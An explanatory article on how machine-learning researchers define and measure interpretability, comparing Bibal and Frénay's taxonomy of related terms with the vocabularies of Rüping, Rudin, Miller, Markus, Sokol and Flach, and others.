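# Interpretability and related terms in machine learning: what the words mean and how interpretability is measured

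## What does it mean to call a model interpretable?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model. A machine-learning program works out a rule from examples, instead of a programmer writing it, and that rule is the model. Some models fit on an index card, and a person could apply them by hand. Others consist of billions of numbers, and even the engineers who trained them often cannot explain in plain terms why a given input leads to a given output. Researchers have written about this difference since at least the 1980s under many names, including comprehensibility, understandability, transparency and mental fit, but they have never agreed on how to measure it.

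In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (2016), Adrien Bibal and Benoît Frénay distinguished between synonyms for interpretability and terms for other properties that depend on it. They also distinguished between scores that a computer can calculate from a model and judgements that only people can make.

### Five kinds of model

Most of the early work concerns classifiers, which assign each new case to one of a fixed set of classes on the basis of its attributes. *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification* (Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor, 1994), the report of a European project that ran about twenty methods on about twenty datasets, gives examples such as sorting machines reading postcodes, lenders rating applicants as good or bad risks, and doctors making a preliminary diagnosis while awaiting definitive test results. The learning program receives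 a training set of cases whose true classes are already known and produces a model. Researchers then run the model on a separate test set, and the proportion of cases it classifies correctly is its accuracy.

The book illustrates the simpler methods with 150 iris flowers, fifty from each of three varieties, and two measurements of each flower's petals. A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests that ends in leaves, each of which carries a class. The tree for the irises goes like this (in centimetres):

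- petal shorter than 2.65: Setosa
- petal longer than 4.95: Virginica
- petal length in between, and width under 1.65: Versicolor
- petal length in between, and width over 1.65: Virginica

The tree misclassifies three of the 150 flowers. Its three tests and four leaves are all nodes, so it has seven in total.

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Weiss and Kapouleas had put the iris model in roughly this form: Setosa if the petal is shorter than 2.65; otherwise Virginica if it is longer than 4.95 or wider than 1.65; otherwise Versicolor. The wording is different, but every flower gets the same class as before, which is why it helps to distinguish a model from its representation, the form in which a person sees it.

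*Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a rule list that predicts whether a person leaving jail or prison will be arrested again within two years. The complete model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors.

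A *linear model* multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For the irises, this means drawing straight lines across a chart of petal width against petal length, which leaves six flowers on the wrong side. A reader can tell from the weight on any attribute whether a larger value raises or lowers the total.

A *support vector machine* (SVM) also draws a boundary between classes, placing it to leave the widest possible gap to the nearest training cases, which are called the support vectors. When no straight boundary separates the classes well, the SVM uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. The class of a new case then depends on a weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors, of which there may be hundreds. With most kernels, there is no single weight for a feature such as petal length.

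A *neural network* consists of layers of connected units. Each unit computes a non-linear function of its inputs and passes the result on, and the last layer gives the class. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections without assigning a meaning to any of them. Michie and colleagues (1994) wrote that networks lacked the "ability to make learned concepts transparent to the user". Craven (1996), in a thesis on extracting decision trees from trained networks, called the models that networks learn "notoriously difficult to understand".

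By convention, decision trees, rule lists and linear models are called white boxes, while SVMs and neural networks are called black boxes. A person can follow a white box from the attributes to the class through steps that are meaningful to them. A black box in this sense provides no such steps, even though anyone with the file can print every number in a neural network. Rudin also uses "black box" for a model that its owner keeps private, such as COMPAS. Its documentation suggests to her that the underlying formula is interpretable, but the public cannot see it because it is a trade secret. Publishing the model would solve this second problem, but it would not make a large neural network any easier to understand.

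The labels "white box" and "black box" are crude even in the first sense. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) points out that nobody would find a decision tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one of five. Linear models have the same problem. In *Making machine learning models interpretable* (2012), Vellido, Martín-Guerrero and Lisboa remarked that almost no problem is interpretable in practice if the model keeps every available attribute. Their good example was a simple linear network that told two types of malignant brain tumour apart using three of almost two hundred variables. Conversely, an SVM is usually labelled a black box, but with a linear kernel it is just a linear model, and its user can read off the weights. Bibal and Frénay complain that researchers rely on intuition, favour white boxes and neglect black ones. They ask for a grey scale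 instead, which would require someone to judge how interpretable a given model is.

### Why people want to understand a model

People want to understand a model as well as know its accuracy, and they have several different reasons. A model that is easy to understand can still be inaccurate. For example, a rule that classifies every iris as Setosa is very easy to understand, but it is wrong about 100 of the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset.

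One reason to want an interpretable model is to be able to check it. A test set shows how often a model is right on cases like those collected, but not what its answers are based on. Rudin describes medical researchers who found that their neural network for chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" printed on the image. Staff use a portable machine for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so the word does help predict illness, but it reflects the hospital's routine rather than the state of the patient's lungs. A model that depends on it can score well at one hospital and fail at the next. Rudin holds that this fault would never have gone unnoticed in an interpretable model. That is probably too strong, since a person can overlook a bad rule in a long list, but a rule that mentioned "portable" would certainly be easier to spot than the same dependence spread over a network's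 weights.

Another use of an interpretable model is to give reasons to the people its decisions affect. In some countries the law requires lenders to give clear reasons for refusing credit, and Bibal and Frénay take this to mean that the lender's model must be interpretable. A lender using a linear model can name the items that brought an applicant's total below the threshold, whereas an SVM provides a list of weighted similarities to past applicants, which few people would accept as a reason. Doctors are also accountable for their diagnoses, and they most want to see the basis for a model's output when it surprises them. Interpretability also matters when people have to apply a procedure by hand, because, according to Michie and colleagues, operators who do not understand the procedure will make mistakes.

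The remaining reason is to learn something from the model. The standard example is Michalski and Chilausky's 1980 study of soybean diseases. Their program derived rules from 290 records of diseased plants, each with 35 attributes and a confirmed diagnosis of one of 15 diseases. Under one rule, a plant has charcoal rot if its leaves are not malformed, its stem is abnormal and its internal discoloration is black. On about 340 new cases, the rules were markedly more accurate than the best rules soybean experts had at the time. The plant pathologist on the project eventually replaced his own reference set with the program's rules, which would have been very hard to do with a table of network weights.

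### Many words and no definition

Cao Feng and Donald Michie retell the soybean story in their chapter of the 1994 book to introduce two terms. A classifier has a good *data fit* if its predictions are accurate. It has a good *mental fit* if it consists of expressions "meaningful to humans and evaluable in the head". The words in the rule therefore have to mean something to the reader, and the working has to be short enough to do without paper. The charcoal rot rule meets both conditions for a plant pathologist, but only the second for someone who has never cut open a soybean stem.

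Feng and Michie added that people in machine learning do not ordinarily accept a classifier without mental fit, however accurate it is. This was already doubtful as a description of the field when they wrote it, and they warned that the trials in their own book had not always met the requirement. Michie had been arguing for mental fit for years. According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), he defined machine learning in the 1980s by two separate axes of performance, predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what the program produces. Researchers could readily measure accuracy but had no comparable way to measure comprehensibility, and the definitions of the 1990s tended to leave comprehensibility out.

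Yves Kodratoff, a French computer scientist, objected to this in the same year the book appeared. An index of the e-mail newsletter KDnuggets, which covers data mining, lists his "comprehensibility manifesto" in the issue of 13 May 1994, and he lectured on it in Vienna that July. The lecture's abstract, *The Comprehensibility Manifesto* (Kodratoff, 1994), describes his search for something that all industrial applications of machine learning had in common. Some needed very simple algorithms and others the most complex available, and some had very noisy data while others could tolerate no noise. All they shared was that users demanded results they could comprehend. "The problem is that we do not understand comprehensibility!" he wrote, and he proposed to make it a research topic in its own right. His evidence is one well-placed observer's impression, and the abstract gives no counts, but the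 impression is a little more credible because he had expected to find a different common feature.

Kodratoff wanted researchers to "find objective definitions of what comprehensibility is". Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) quote him in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* and comment that not much has changed since. They list understandability, interpretability, comprehensibility, plausibility, trustworthiness and justifiability as names for the concept, with slightly different shades of meaning. Leblanc and Germain (2023), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, still describe an abstract idea that has collected many labels and preconceptions. Rudin argues that there can be no all-purpose definition because interpretability depends on the domain; having few variables may be a virtue in one field and irrelevant in another. Her argument counts against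 a single formula for every field, but it allows a general definition that mentions the reader and the task, with the details filled in case by case.

Without a definition of "comprehensible", researchers mostly treated it as meaning "small". They counted the nodes of a tree or the conditions in a rule, and reported a lower count as a gain in comprehensibility. In 2000 Michael Pazzani pointed out that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to comprehend, or that size is the only thing that affects how well they comprehend a model. Without such evidence, a paper that reported a more comprehensible tree had shown only that the tree was smaller. Bibal and Frénay quote Pazzani's remark and add that, according to a 2011 paper, the situation had not changed. Larger experiments followed, including *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which had 3,800 participants.

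### Two questions, and why the second needs a proxy

Calling a model interpretable raises one question about words and another about measurement. The first is which terms name the same property and which name something else. The second is how to tell whether one model has more of a given property than another. Confusion over the first can make answers to the second misleading. Suppose one team asks doctors which of two decision trees they would be willing to use on a ward, while another team times students as they apply the same two trees to made-up patients. The doctors prefer the larger tree, and the students are faster with the smaller one. If both teams say they measured "interpretability", their results seem to conflict, but one team measured willingness to adopt a model and the other measured ease of use.

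Interpretability would be difficult to measure even if everyone agreed on the terms, because understanding depends on the reader. A rule that is clear to a pathologist can mean nothing to a statistician. Vellido and colleagues observe that people make sense of a model through verbal and visual metaphors, which introduce subjectivity, but they think researchers can at least partly assess and control the influence of prior beliefs. Because researchers can't measure understanding directly, they use a proxy, a quantity they can measure and assume rises and falls with understanding. Schools use exam marks in the same way to judge what pupils know.

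The number of nodes in a tree is a proxy of this kind. It is trivial to compute and does not depend on who measures it. A learning program can also use it to compare thousands of candidate trees, which no panel of readers could do. Measures that come from people are closer proxies, but they are still proxies, because someone may claim to understand a model and be mistaken, or apply it correctly by rote.

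The iris example gives some reason for caution about relying on counts. The tree has four leaves and the rule list has three entries, so the list is simpler by that count, although the two classify every flower identically. The list is shorter partly because it has an "or" in the middle and partly because it depends on the order of reading. A flower with a short, wide petal satisfies both of the first two conditions, and only their order determines that it is classified as a Setosa. Some readers may find the list easier than the tree and others may find it harder, but the count doesn't reflect this difference.

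## How do Bibal and Frénay sort the terms?

Bibal and Frénay meant their structure to help readers, who can't tell from titles alone whether a paper about "comprehensible" models and one about "usable" models deal with the same problem. The structure has two levels. The first contains interpretability and its synonyms. The second contains other properties that, according to Bibal and Frénay, can't be measured without measuring interpretability too.

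### Two levels and two arrows

They drew the relationships between the terms as a diagram with two kinds of arrow, both defined by measurement. A double-headed arrow connects synonyms and means that measuring one term is equivalent to measuring the other. For example, a team that has measured how comprehensible a decision tree is doesn't need a second experiment to measure how understandable it is.

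A single-headed arrow from A to B means that measuring B requires measuring A. One arrow runs from interpretability to justifiability, because an expert has to understand a model before judging whether it agrees with existing knowledge. There is no arrow back, since someone can understand a model without knowing whether it agrees with that knowledge.

Bibal and Frénay discuss more terms than they put in the diagram:

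| Term | Place | How they describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | First level | An interpretable model is one that a person can understand |
| Comprehensibility | First level | Several authors use it as a strict synonym |
| Mental fit | First level | A person's ability to grasp and evaluate the model |
| Explanatory | First level | An explanatory model relates attributes to outcomes clearly and meaningfully |
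| Usability | Second level | No definition, only a link to interpretability |
| Acceptability | Second level | Experts can refuse a model that they understand |
| Interestingness | Second level | A model can be interpretable and still uninteresting |
| Justifiability | Second level | An expert has to judge whether the model agrees with domain knowledge |
| Accuracy, efficiency | Neither | Parts of interpretability, alongside understandability |
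| Data fit | Neither | Predictive accuracy, in contrast to mental fit |
| Simplicity, sparsity, transparency | Neither | Closely linked to interpretability |
| Explainability | Neither | Some authors link it to interpretability |

Simplicity and sparsity (using few attributes) are close to what researchers count when they report the size of a model. If simplicity were on the first level, the double-headed arrow would imply that every count of nodes measures interpretability. Bibal and Frénay think nobody has shown this, so they had good reason to leave simplicity off that level.

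### Rüping's three parts of interpretability

Accuracy and efficiency are harder to classify. Bibal and Frénay treat understandability as a synonym of interpretability, but they also report a division of interpretability into the three sub-problems of understandability, accuracy and efficiency. The division comes from Rüping's doctoral thesis on making classifiers easier to understand, *Learning Interpretable Models* (2006).

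For Rüping, understanding a formal statement means relating it to things in the world and being able to reason about what follows from it. In his example, "rhinoceroses can fly", everyone knows what the words refer to and can work out the implications for aircraft safety, although hardly anyone believes the sentence. Understanding a model is therefore different from believing it, and also from knowing how a learning program arrived at it.

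Rüping adds accuracy because one can always produce a trivial hypothesis that is easy to understand but has no connection to the data, such as the rule that classifies every iris as Setosa. He concludes that a model's interpretability is meaningful only in relation to how valid the model is.

Rüping includes efficiency because making a model more understandable takes repeated exchanges between the user and the software, and the user has limited time for them. The techniques must therefore run fast enough for the user to inspect and adjust the model along the way. Bibal and Frénay instead take efficiency to be the time available to a user for understanding the model. They argue that without such a limit any model could count as understandable, because someone with infinite time could work through it. Their argument is sensible, but it concerns reading time, whereas Rüping was writing about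 the speed of the techniques.

If interpretability consists of understandability, accuracy and efficiency, then understandability is only one part of it and can't be strictly synonymous with it. The double-headed arrow implies that a rule can't score differently on the two, but the all-Setosa rule would score perfectly on understandability and poorly on interpretability.

Rüping was probably not analysing the meaning of "interpretability". He introduced the three as "connected, sometimes competing goals" and organised his thesis around them. He also calls accuracy and interpretability "often conflicting goals", which would be odd if one were part of the other. On this reading, accuracy and efficiency are things to look after while making a model interpretable, and the terms grouped as synonyms can remain so. However, Rüping encouraged the other reading by captioning his diagram "Three goals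 of interpretability".

### Does an acceptable model have to be interpretable?

Bibal and Frénay write that "an acceptable model has to be interpretable, but not vice-versa". Their example of an interpretable model that may not be acceptable is a three-node tree, which medical experts could read easily but might reject as too simple. They took the example from Alex Freitas's 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible classification models*.

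Freitas also remarked that some users accept a model on its accuracy alone. If so, people can accept a model without understanding it, which is a problem for the first half of the sentence. For example, the operator of a machine that sorts letters by postcode wants the letters to go into the right bags and may never ask how the machine reads a seven.

The claim is believable if it is limited to users who have to answer for the decision. Bibal and Frénay argue mostly from medicine, where they say experts must understand the reasoning behind a diagnosis before they accept a model. But the limited claim is only about doctors and people in similar positions. It doesn't follow from what acceptability is, so it can't support an arrow that is supposed to hold for every user.

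Another way to defend Bibal and Frénay is to read "acceptable" as "deserving to be accepted". The postal operator's indifference would then be irrelevant. But the example of the rejected tree concerns what experts are in fact willing to adopt, so Bibal and Frénay would lose their own evidence that the two properties differ, and the first defense preserves more of their argument.

The claim is stronger for interestingness. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) presents a method that aims for interesting classifiers rather than accurate ones, and argues that interpretability is necessary for this but not sufficient. People must be able to interpret a feature to call it interesting, but the feature must also be unexpected and have implications. The claim holds even in an apparent exception, where an opaque network predicts a disease from records that doctors had thought uninformative. The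 doctors would be interested in the fact that the prediction worked, but they would have learned nothing from the contents of the model.

### Measurement and dependence

Bibal and Frénay describe the relation between the levels in three ways. In the diagram's caption, measuring a second-level property requires measuring interpretability. In the sentence about acceptable models, a model must be interpretable to have such a property. In the conclusion, the second-level terms depend on interpretability "to be defined". Bibal and Frénay use these claims interchangeably, although none implies either of the others.

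Needing to measure A in order to measure B does not show that B depends on A. A surveyor who works out a tree's height from its shadow has to measure the shadow, but the tree would be just as tall on a cloudy day. B can also depend on A even if we can measure B without measuring A. For example, a fire depends on oxygen, but we can measure its temperature with a suitable thermometer without measuring the oxygen.

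Taken literally, the caption is wrong about acceptability, because a team can ask doctors whether they would use a certain tree on the ward and count the answers without testing whether anyone understood it. The best defence of the caption is that the team would not know what to do with the result. Doctors who refuse may have been unable to follow the tree, and a clearer diagram might then help. If they followed it but found it crude, the team needs a different tree. Only a measure of interpretability can distinguish these cases. The arrow is therefore good advice about designing a study, but not a requirement for measuring acceptability.

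Justifiability raises a similar difficulty. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by the user's prior knowledge. A program can check some constraints on a network that nobody understands. For example, it could raise every loan applicant's income, keep everything else the same, and count how often the predicted risk of default goes up. Fürnkranz and colleagues still hold that a person must comprehend a concept before checking it against existing knowledge. One point in favour of their view is that the program can test only the constraints that somebody thought to write down. Probably nobody would have listed "ignore the word 'portable'" for the chest X-ray network, but an expert who saw that word in a rule could object at once.

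The most awkward case is research that Bibal and Frénay themselves cite as a way to measure interpretability. In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (2014), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues called comprehensibility "ill-defined and hence difficult to measure", so they gave people tasks to do with a tree, such as classifying a case, explaining the tree or finding interesting properties in it. They later used such tasks in a larger survey, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016).

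The classification task checks how well people can use the tree, so Piltaver and colleagues measure comprehensibility through usability. The arrow in the diagram implies the opposite order, with interpretability measured before usability. If measuring usability required measuring interpretability first, and measuring interpretability required watching people use the model, neither could be measured.

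People often measure something hidden through one of its effects. For example, they measure temperature by the length of a column of mercury, which depends on the temperature. If using a tree well depends on understanding it, then performance with the tree is a natural gauge of understanding, so the practice of Piltaver and colleagues does fit the idea that usability depends on interpretability. But it doesn't fit the caption, which treats the dependence as the order in which the two are measured.

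"Usability" also covers a wide range of uses, from sorting a few test cases with a tree to relying on it every day at work. A researcher can use the sorting task to gauge understanding and then ask whether understanding leads to daily use.

The second level can also influence the first. Rüping warned that surveys have trouble separating how well people understand a model from whether they believe it, because a model may seem clearer when it agrees with what they already know. Two equally simple rules could then get different interpretability scores because one is more justifiable. Understanding may still have to come first, but a low score on the first level may result from a problem on the second.

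### What the authors changed by 2020

The boundaries between the second-level terms were unsettled from the start. In a one-page abstract from the same year, *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), Bibal and Frénay summarise their survey and name only usability and justifiability as separate properties. The tree that doctors reject, which illustrates acceptability in the full paper, is an example of usability in the abstract. A model is not usable, they write, if it "is rejected despite an acceptable accuracy". Lack of space may explain the missing terms, but it doesn't explain why the example moved. Bibal and Frénay evidently had no firm line between a model that people can't use and one that they won't use. They do call interpretability "more fundamental" in the abstract, so the basic order is the same.

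Bibal's doctoral thesis, *Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020), reproduces the diagram with all nine terms but gives the single-headed arrow a new meaning. An arrow from A to B now means that the concept behind A depends on the concept behind B. This reverses the direction used in 2016, and the arrow no longer refers to measurement. The new meaning is an improvement because the tasks of Piltaver and colleagues, which Bibal describes as proxies for interpretability, are no longer a counterexample. Freitas's remark is still a problem, because a user who cares only about accuracy seems to have a concept of an acceptable model that doesn't involve understanding.

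The thesis also defines interpretability, which the 2016 paper does not. A model is interpretable if the user's level of expertise allows them to understand it through its representation within a given time limit. The time limit resembles Bibal and Frénay's earlier reading of Rüping's efficiency, though Bibal now draws on a survey by Guidotti and colleagues for it. The definition leaves out accuracy, which resolves the conflict over Rüping's three parts in favour of understanding alone. Under this definition, the same tree can be interpretable for a specialist who has an afternoon to study it but not for a novice who has one minute.

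The treatment of explainability changed the most. Bibal and Frénay did not give it a separate category in 2016. In a 2020 article reprinted in the thesis, they and two legal scholars wrote that researchers had often used it as a synonym for interpretability, but that the two terms were "beginning to have different meanings". In the thesis, Bibal defines interpretability as a property of the model and its representation, and explainability as a model's capacity to be explained by external tools. People turn to explainability when a model is not interpretable, usually because they chose a black box for its accuracy.

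His main example of such a tool is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. LIME generates new cases similar to the one in question, collects the black box's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to those predictions. The simple model shows roughly how the black box behaves for similar cases, without anyone having to examine its internals.

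The 2020 diagram still lists "explanatory" among the synonyms. This is defensible, although it looks like an oversight. An explanatory model makes the relation between attributes and outcomes clear by itself, whereas an explainable model may be completely opaque, as long as something else can explain it.

The example of refused credit shows the change most clearly. In 2016, Bibal and Frénay treated a lender's duty to give reasons as a demand for an interpretable model, but in 2020 Bibal used the same duty as a reason why black boxes sometimes need explaining.

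His chapter on the law sorts the European and Belgian rules for private companies into four levels of strictness. A company may have to disclose the main features its model uses, all of the features, the way they combine in a decision, or the whole model. Bibal thinks only the last requirement makes interpretable models practically mandatory. For the third, he suggests that a black box with a tool such as LIME can give an approximate answer. If that is right, a model can be acceptable to a regulator without being interpretable, and the 2016 sentence should say that an acceptable model has to be interpretable or explainable, at least for users who care about reasons.

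### How later authors have used the structure

Fürnkranz and colleagues adapted this structure. They keep nearly the same groups of terms but treat them all as aspects of interpretability, whereas Bibal and Frénay treat interpretability as one property and several of the others as properties that depend on it. The synonyms become *syntactic* interpretability, the ability to comprehend what the model encodes. Justifiability becomes *epistemic* interpretability, which also includes "explanatory", a term they take to mean explainability. Usability, acceptability and interestingness become *pragmatic* interpretability, which concerns whether the model serves its purpose.

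Bibal and Frénay give two examples of weather models that are easy to apply. In the first, the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which conflicts with what people know about weather. The second predicts roughly the same temperature tomorrow as today, which agrees with experience, but few people would be satisfied with that forecast.

Whether to call these three aspects of one property or three separate properties is partly a matter of taste. But if "interpretability" covers all three, a reported gain in it could mean that people understood the model better or that they liked it more. Bibal and Frénay wanted to remove this confusion, and their narrower use of the word is safer for anyone comparing results.

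Fürnkranz and colleagues agree that syntactic interpretability is a prerequisite for the rest. They add that epistemic interpretability is a prerequisite for pragmatic interpretability, since a model that conflicts with a user's prior knowledge will have little value for that user. This second claim is doubtful for interestingness, because Rüping, citing earlier work on data mining, observed that patterns are more informative if they contradict what people already know. If such a pattern holds up, it may be the most valuable one to an expert.

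More recent papers keep some parts of this structure and change others. Much like Bibal's thesis, *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) distinguishes interpretable models, which people can follow without external aids, from explanations, which give only a partial view of a model that may be too complex to trace. *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability* (2025) splits understandability, a first-level term, into six dimensions, including memory cost, logical consistency and semantic fit. If a model can do well on one dimension and badly on another, a single score for understandability will hide the difference.

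A questionnaire from October 2026 conflicts with the double-headed arrow. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg et al. (2026) adapted a scale by Vilone and Longo that has separate items for comprehensibility, mental fit and interestingness, with no order of dependence among them. The comprehensibility item covers whether the structure of an explanation is unclear, and the mental fit item covers whether the explanation allows the respondent to understand the model's logic. A respondent could easily find an explanation well laid out and still not understand how the model works, so measuring comprehensibility is not equivalent to measuring mental fit.

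The scale may not count against the arrow, because its items are about explanations and Bibal and Frénay were writing about models. For a small decision tree, which serves as its own explanation, people would probably give the same answer about the model and the explanation. Their answers can differ when the explanation is a separate object, as it is for a black box. The scale also includes the item "I have learned something from the explanation", which seems to be about interestingness, but Rossberg et al. list it under "actionability".

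## Are understandability, comprehensibility and explainability the same thing?

Bibal and Frénay treated understandability and comprehensibility as synonyms of interpretability, so in their scheme, measuring one means measuring all three. Other researchers disagree about these terms and about explainability, which was not in the 2016 diagram. One way to judge the competing schemes is to ask whether merging two terms would change any measurement. By that test, understandability and comprehensibility can usually be treated as the same thing, but explainability needs its own term because it often involves a separate explanation, which can be easy to understand and still be wrong about the model.

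### Six vocabularies

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 publications and criticized researchers for using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They define interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, which covers anything the model does to clarify its workings. They consider understandability the most essential concept and say it depends on the audience as well as the model.

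Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to one another. He equates interpretability with explainability and treats explanation as one way to achieve it, along with making the decisions themselves easier to understand.

In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) treat comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability as one concept, which they call interpretability. They define explainability more broadly, as interpretability plus fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model. They see no practical need for the distinction Doran and colleagues make between comprehensible models, which may be opaque, and interpretable models, which must be transparent.

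In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) focus on the person receiving the explanation. They define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding" and treat most of the other terms as system properties that may or may not produce such insights. Rudin distinguishes models that people can understand directly from black boxes explained by a second model.

| Term | Source | Meaning |
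|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | People grasp what the model does without needing its internal structure |
| Understandability | Markus and colleagues | The same as interpretability |
| Comprehensibility | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The learning program expresses what it has learned in a form people can understand |
| Comprehensibility | Doran and colleagues | A property that even an opaque model can have |
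| Comprehensibility | Markus and colleagues | The same as interpretability |
| Interpretability | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far a model makes sense to an observer |
| Interpretability | Doran and colleagues | A property that only a transparent model can have |
| Interpretability | Miller | How far an observer can understand the cause of a decision |
| Interpretability | Markus and colleagues | How far a person can understand an explanation, which must be clear and compact |
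| Interpretability | Rudin | Usually, limits on a model's form that make it useful to someone or consistent with domain knowledge |
| Transparency | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The model is understandable by itself |
| Transparency | Doran and colleagues | People can see the workings and follow the mathematics from input to output |
| Transparency | Markus and colleagues | The model is interpretable by itself |
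| Explainability | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The reasons and details a model offers a particular audience to clarify its workings |
| Explainability | Miller | The same as interpretability |
| Explainability | Markus and colleagues | Interpretability plus fidelity |
| Explainability | Sokol and Flach | Insights that lead a person to understanding |
| Explainability | Rudin | The use of a second model to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour |

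Sokol and Flach complain that many definitions in the field are circular because they define one of these terms using another. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do this too. They call interpretability passive but then define it as the ability to explain something, or give its meaning, in "understandable terms". This definition sounds active, and it leaves "understandable" undefined.

Markus and colleagues try to avoid circular definitions by listing components that someone could check. They call an explanation interpretable if it is clear (it gives a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases) and compact. They call it faithful if it is complete (it contains enough information to work out the output from the input) and sound (true to the model). Sokol and Flach object that an explanation can satisfy such a list without improving anyone's comprehension. For example, the charcoal rot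 rule for soybeans is clear and compact, but most people would learn little from it.

### One network under each vocabulary

Miller illustrates his paper with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. In his simplified table, spiders have eight legs and the others have six. Suppose the program is a neural network that prints a sentence with each label, such as "Spider, because it has eight legs". An entomologist can understand the sentence but not the network's weights.

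Rudin would call this network a black box and say that adding a sentence does not make it interpretable. Doran and colleagues would also deny that it is interpretable, since nobody can follow its workings, but they could still call it comprehensible. By the definitions in Bibal's thesis, it is explainable but not interpretable. For Miller, the network is interpretable to the extent that the sentence helps the entomologist understand the cause of the decision, and "explainable" means the same thing.

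Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could call the network either interpretable or uninterpretable. It lacks the passive characteristic, because it makes no sense to someone who inspects it, but it does provide a meaning in understandable terms. Markus and colleagues would call the sentence interpretable and the network uninterpretable, and they would call the system as a whole explainable only if its sentences were also faithful. The sentence about the spider is complete, because eight legs are enough to determine the label. "Beetle, because it has six legs" would be incomplete, because bees and flies also have six legs.

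Sokol and Flach would ask who was reading the sentence and what that person had understood. They suggest testing this with questions, much as teachers test pupils. For example, an examiner could show the entomologist a picture of a spider that has lost two legs and ask which label the network will give it.

The definitions disagree more if the sentence is false. Suppose most of the spiders in the training pictures were sitting on webs, and the network mainly responds to the web. The sentence is as short and clear as before, so Markus and colleagues could still call it interpretable, but it is no longer sound and the system is no longer explainable. In Miller's sense, interpretability is now low, because the entomologist attributes the decision to something that played little part in it. Two teams could study the same users and correctly report, by their own definitions, high interpretability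 in one paper and low in the other.

### Which distinctions change a measurement?

The distinction Barredo Arrieta and colleagues draw between understandability and comprehensibility can affect the result of a test. After watching a network label a few hundred pictures, someone might predict its next label quite well without being able to describe any rule it follows. That person would do well on a test of understandability, which concerns what the model does, but badly on a test of comprehensibility, which concerns what it has learned.

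Sokol and Flach describe a similar difference with a light switch. A person with a functional understanding knows that flipping the switch lights the bulb, while a person with a structural understanding also knows about the circuit and the filament. But "understandability" could refer to one of these tests and "comprehensibility" to the other only by convention. With a small decision tree, readers would use the same diagram to pass both. A study could use the two words interchangeably without losing anything, as long as it reported what people had to do.

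Doran and colleagues require transparency, but dropping that requirement would not change the score of anyone who sees only the printed sentences. If one copy of the spider network were open to inspection and another were locked on a company's server, the entomologist would get the same sentences from both and should do equally well on any test about them. Markus and colleagues argue that transparency affects fidelity instead, because hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe a model. This is partly right. An outsider can send pictures to the locked network and check whether an explanation predicts its labels, but it is much harder to check whether the explanation relies on the same features as the network.

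An example from Rudin shows why both checks matter. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an explanatory model could match the predictions fairly accurately with a rule based on race. It would score well on agreement even though the original model never used race. Rudin proposes calling explanatory models like this "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

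The distinction between an interpretable model and an explained one matters most for measurement. A rule list that serves as its own explanation has perfect fidelity by design, but a separate explanation of a black box has to be tested for fidelity, which users' clarity ratings do not measure. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has little reason to trust it.

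She goes further and writes that "explanations must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Her argument works for explanations meant to substitute for the whole model, but not for narrower statements. For example, "Without the web, the network would have printed 'beetle'" can be exactly true, and anyone who can run the network can check it by editing the picture.

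Miller can still keep his single term, as long as researchers compare what users believe with the actual cause of the decision. If they only asked users whether the sentence was clear, they would miss the error about the web.

Whether a property is passive or active does not seem to change any measurement by itself. A printed tree is passive, and a program that reads out the path for a particular flower is active, but both give the reader the same tests in the same order. If people did better with one of them, the difference in representation would be enough to explain why.

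How much of the model people have to understand matters more. Sokol and Flach note that many people cannot reason about a drawing of a large decision tree, even though the tree is transparent. A program can help by finding a neighbouring leaf with a different class and reporting the test that separates the two. This report is completely accurate, but its readers might do well on questions about that decision and badly on questions about the whole tree, so researchers have to state which kind they asked.

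Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, gives each term its own number between 0 and 1, so dropping a term can change the result. He multiplies three of them:

E = I × C × U

E is explainability. I is interpretability, which is highest when the system's mechanism is fully accessible. C is completeness, or how closely the explanation follows the relation between inputs and outputs. U is understandability, for which one of his two formulas is

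U = exp(−(w / 3t)²)

where w is the complexity of the explanation and t is the complexity that the user can tolerate.

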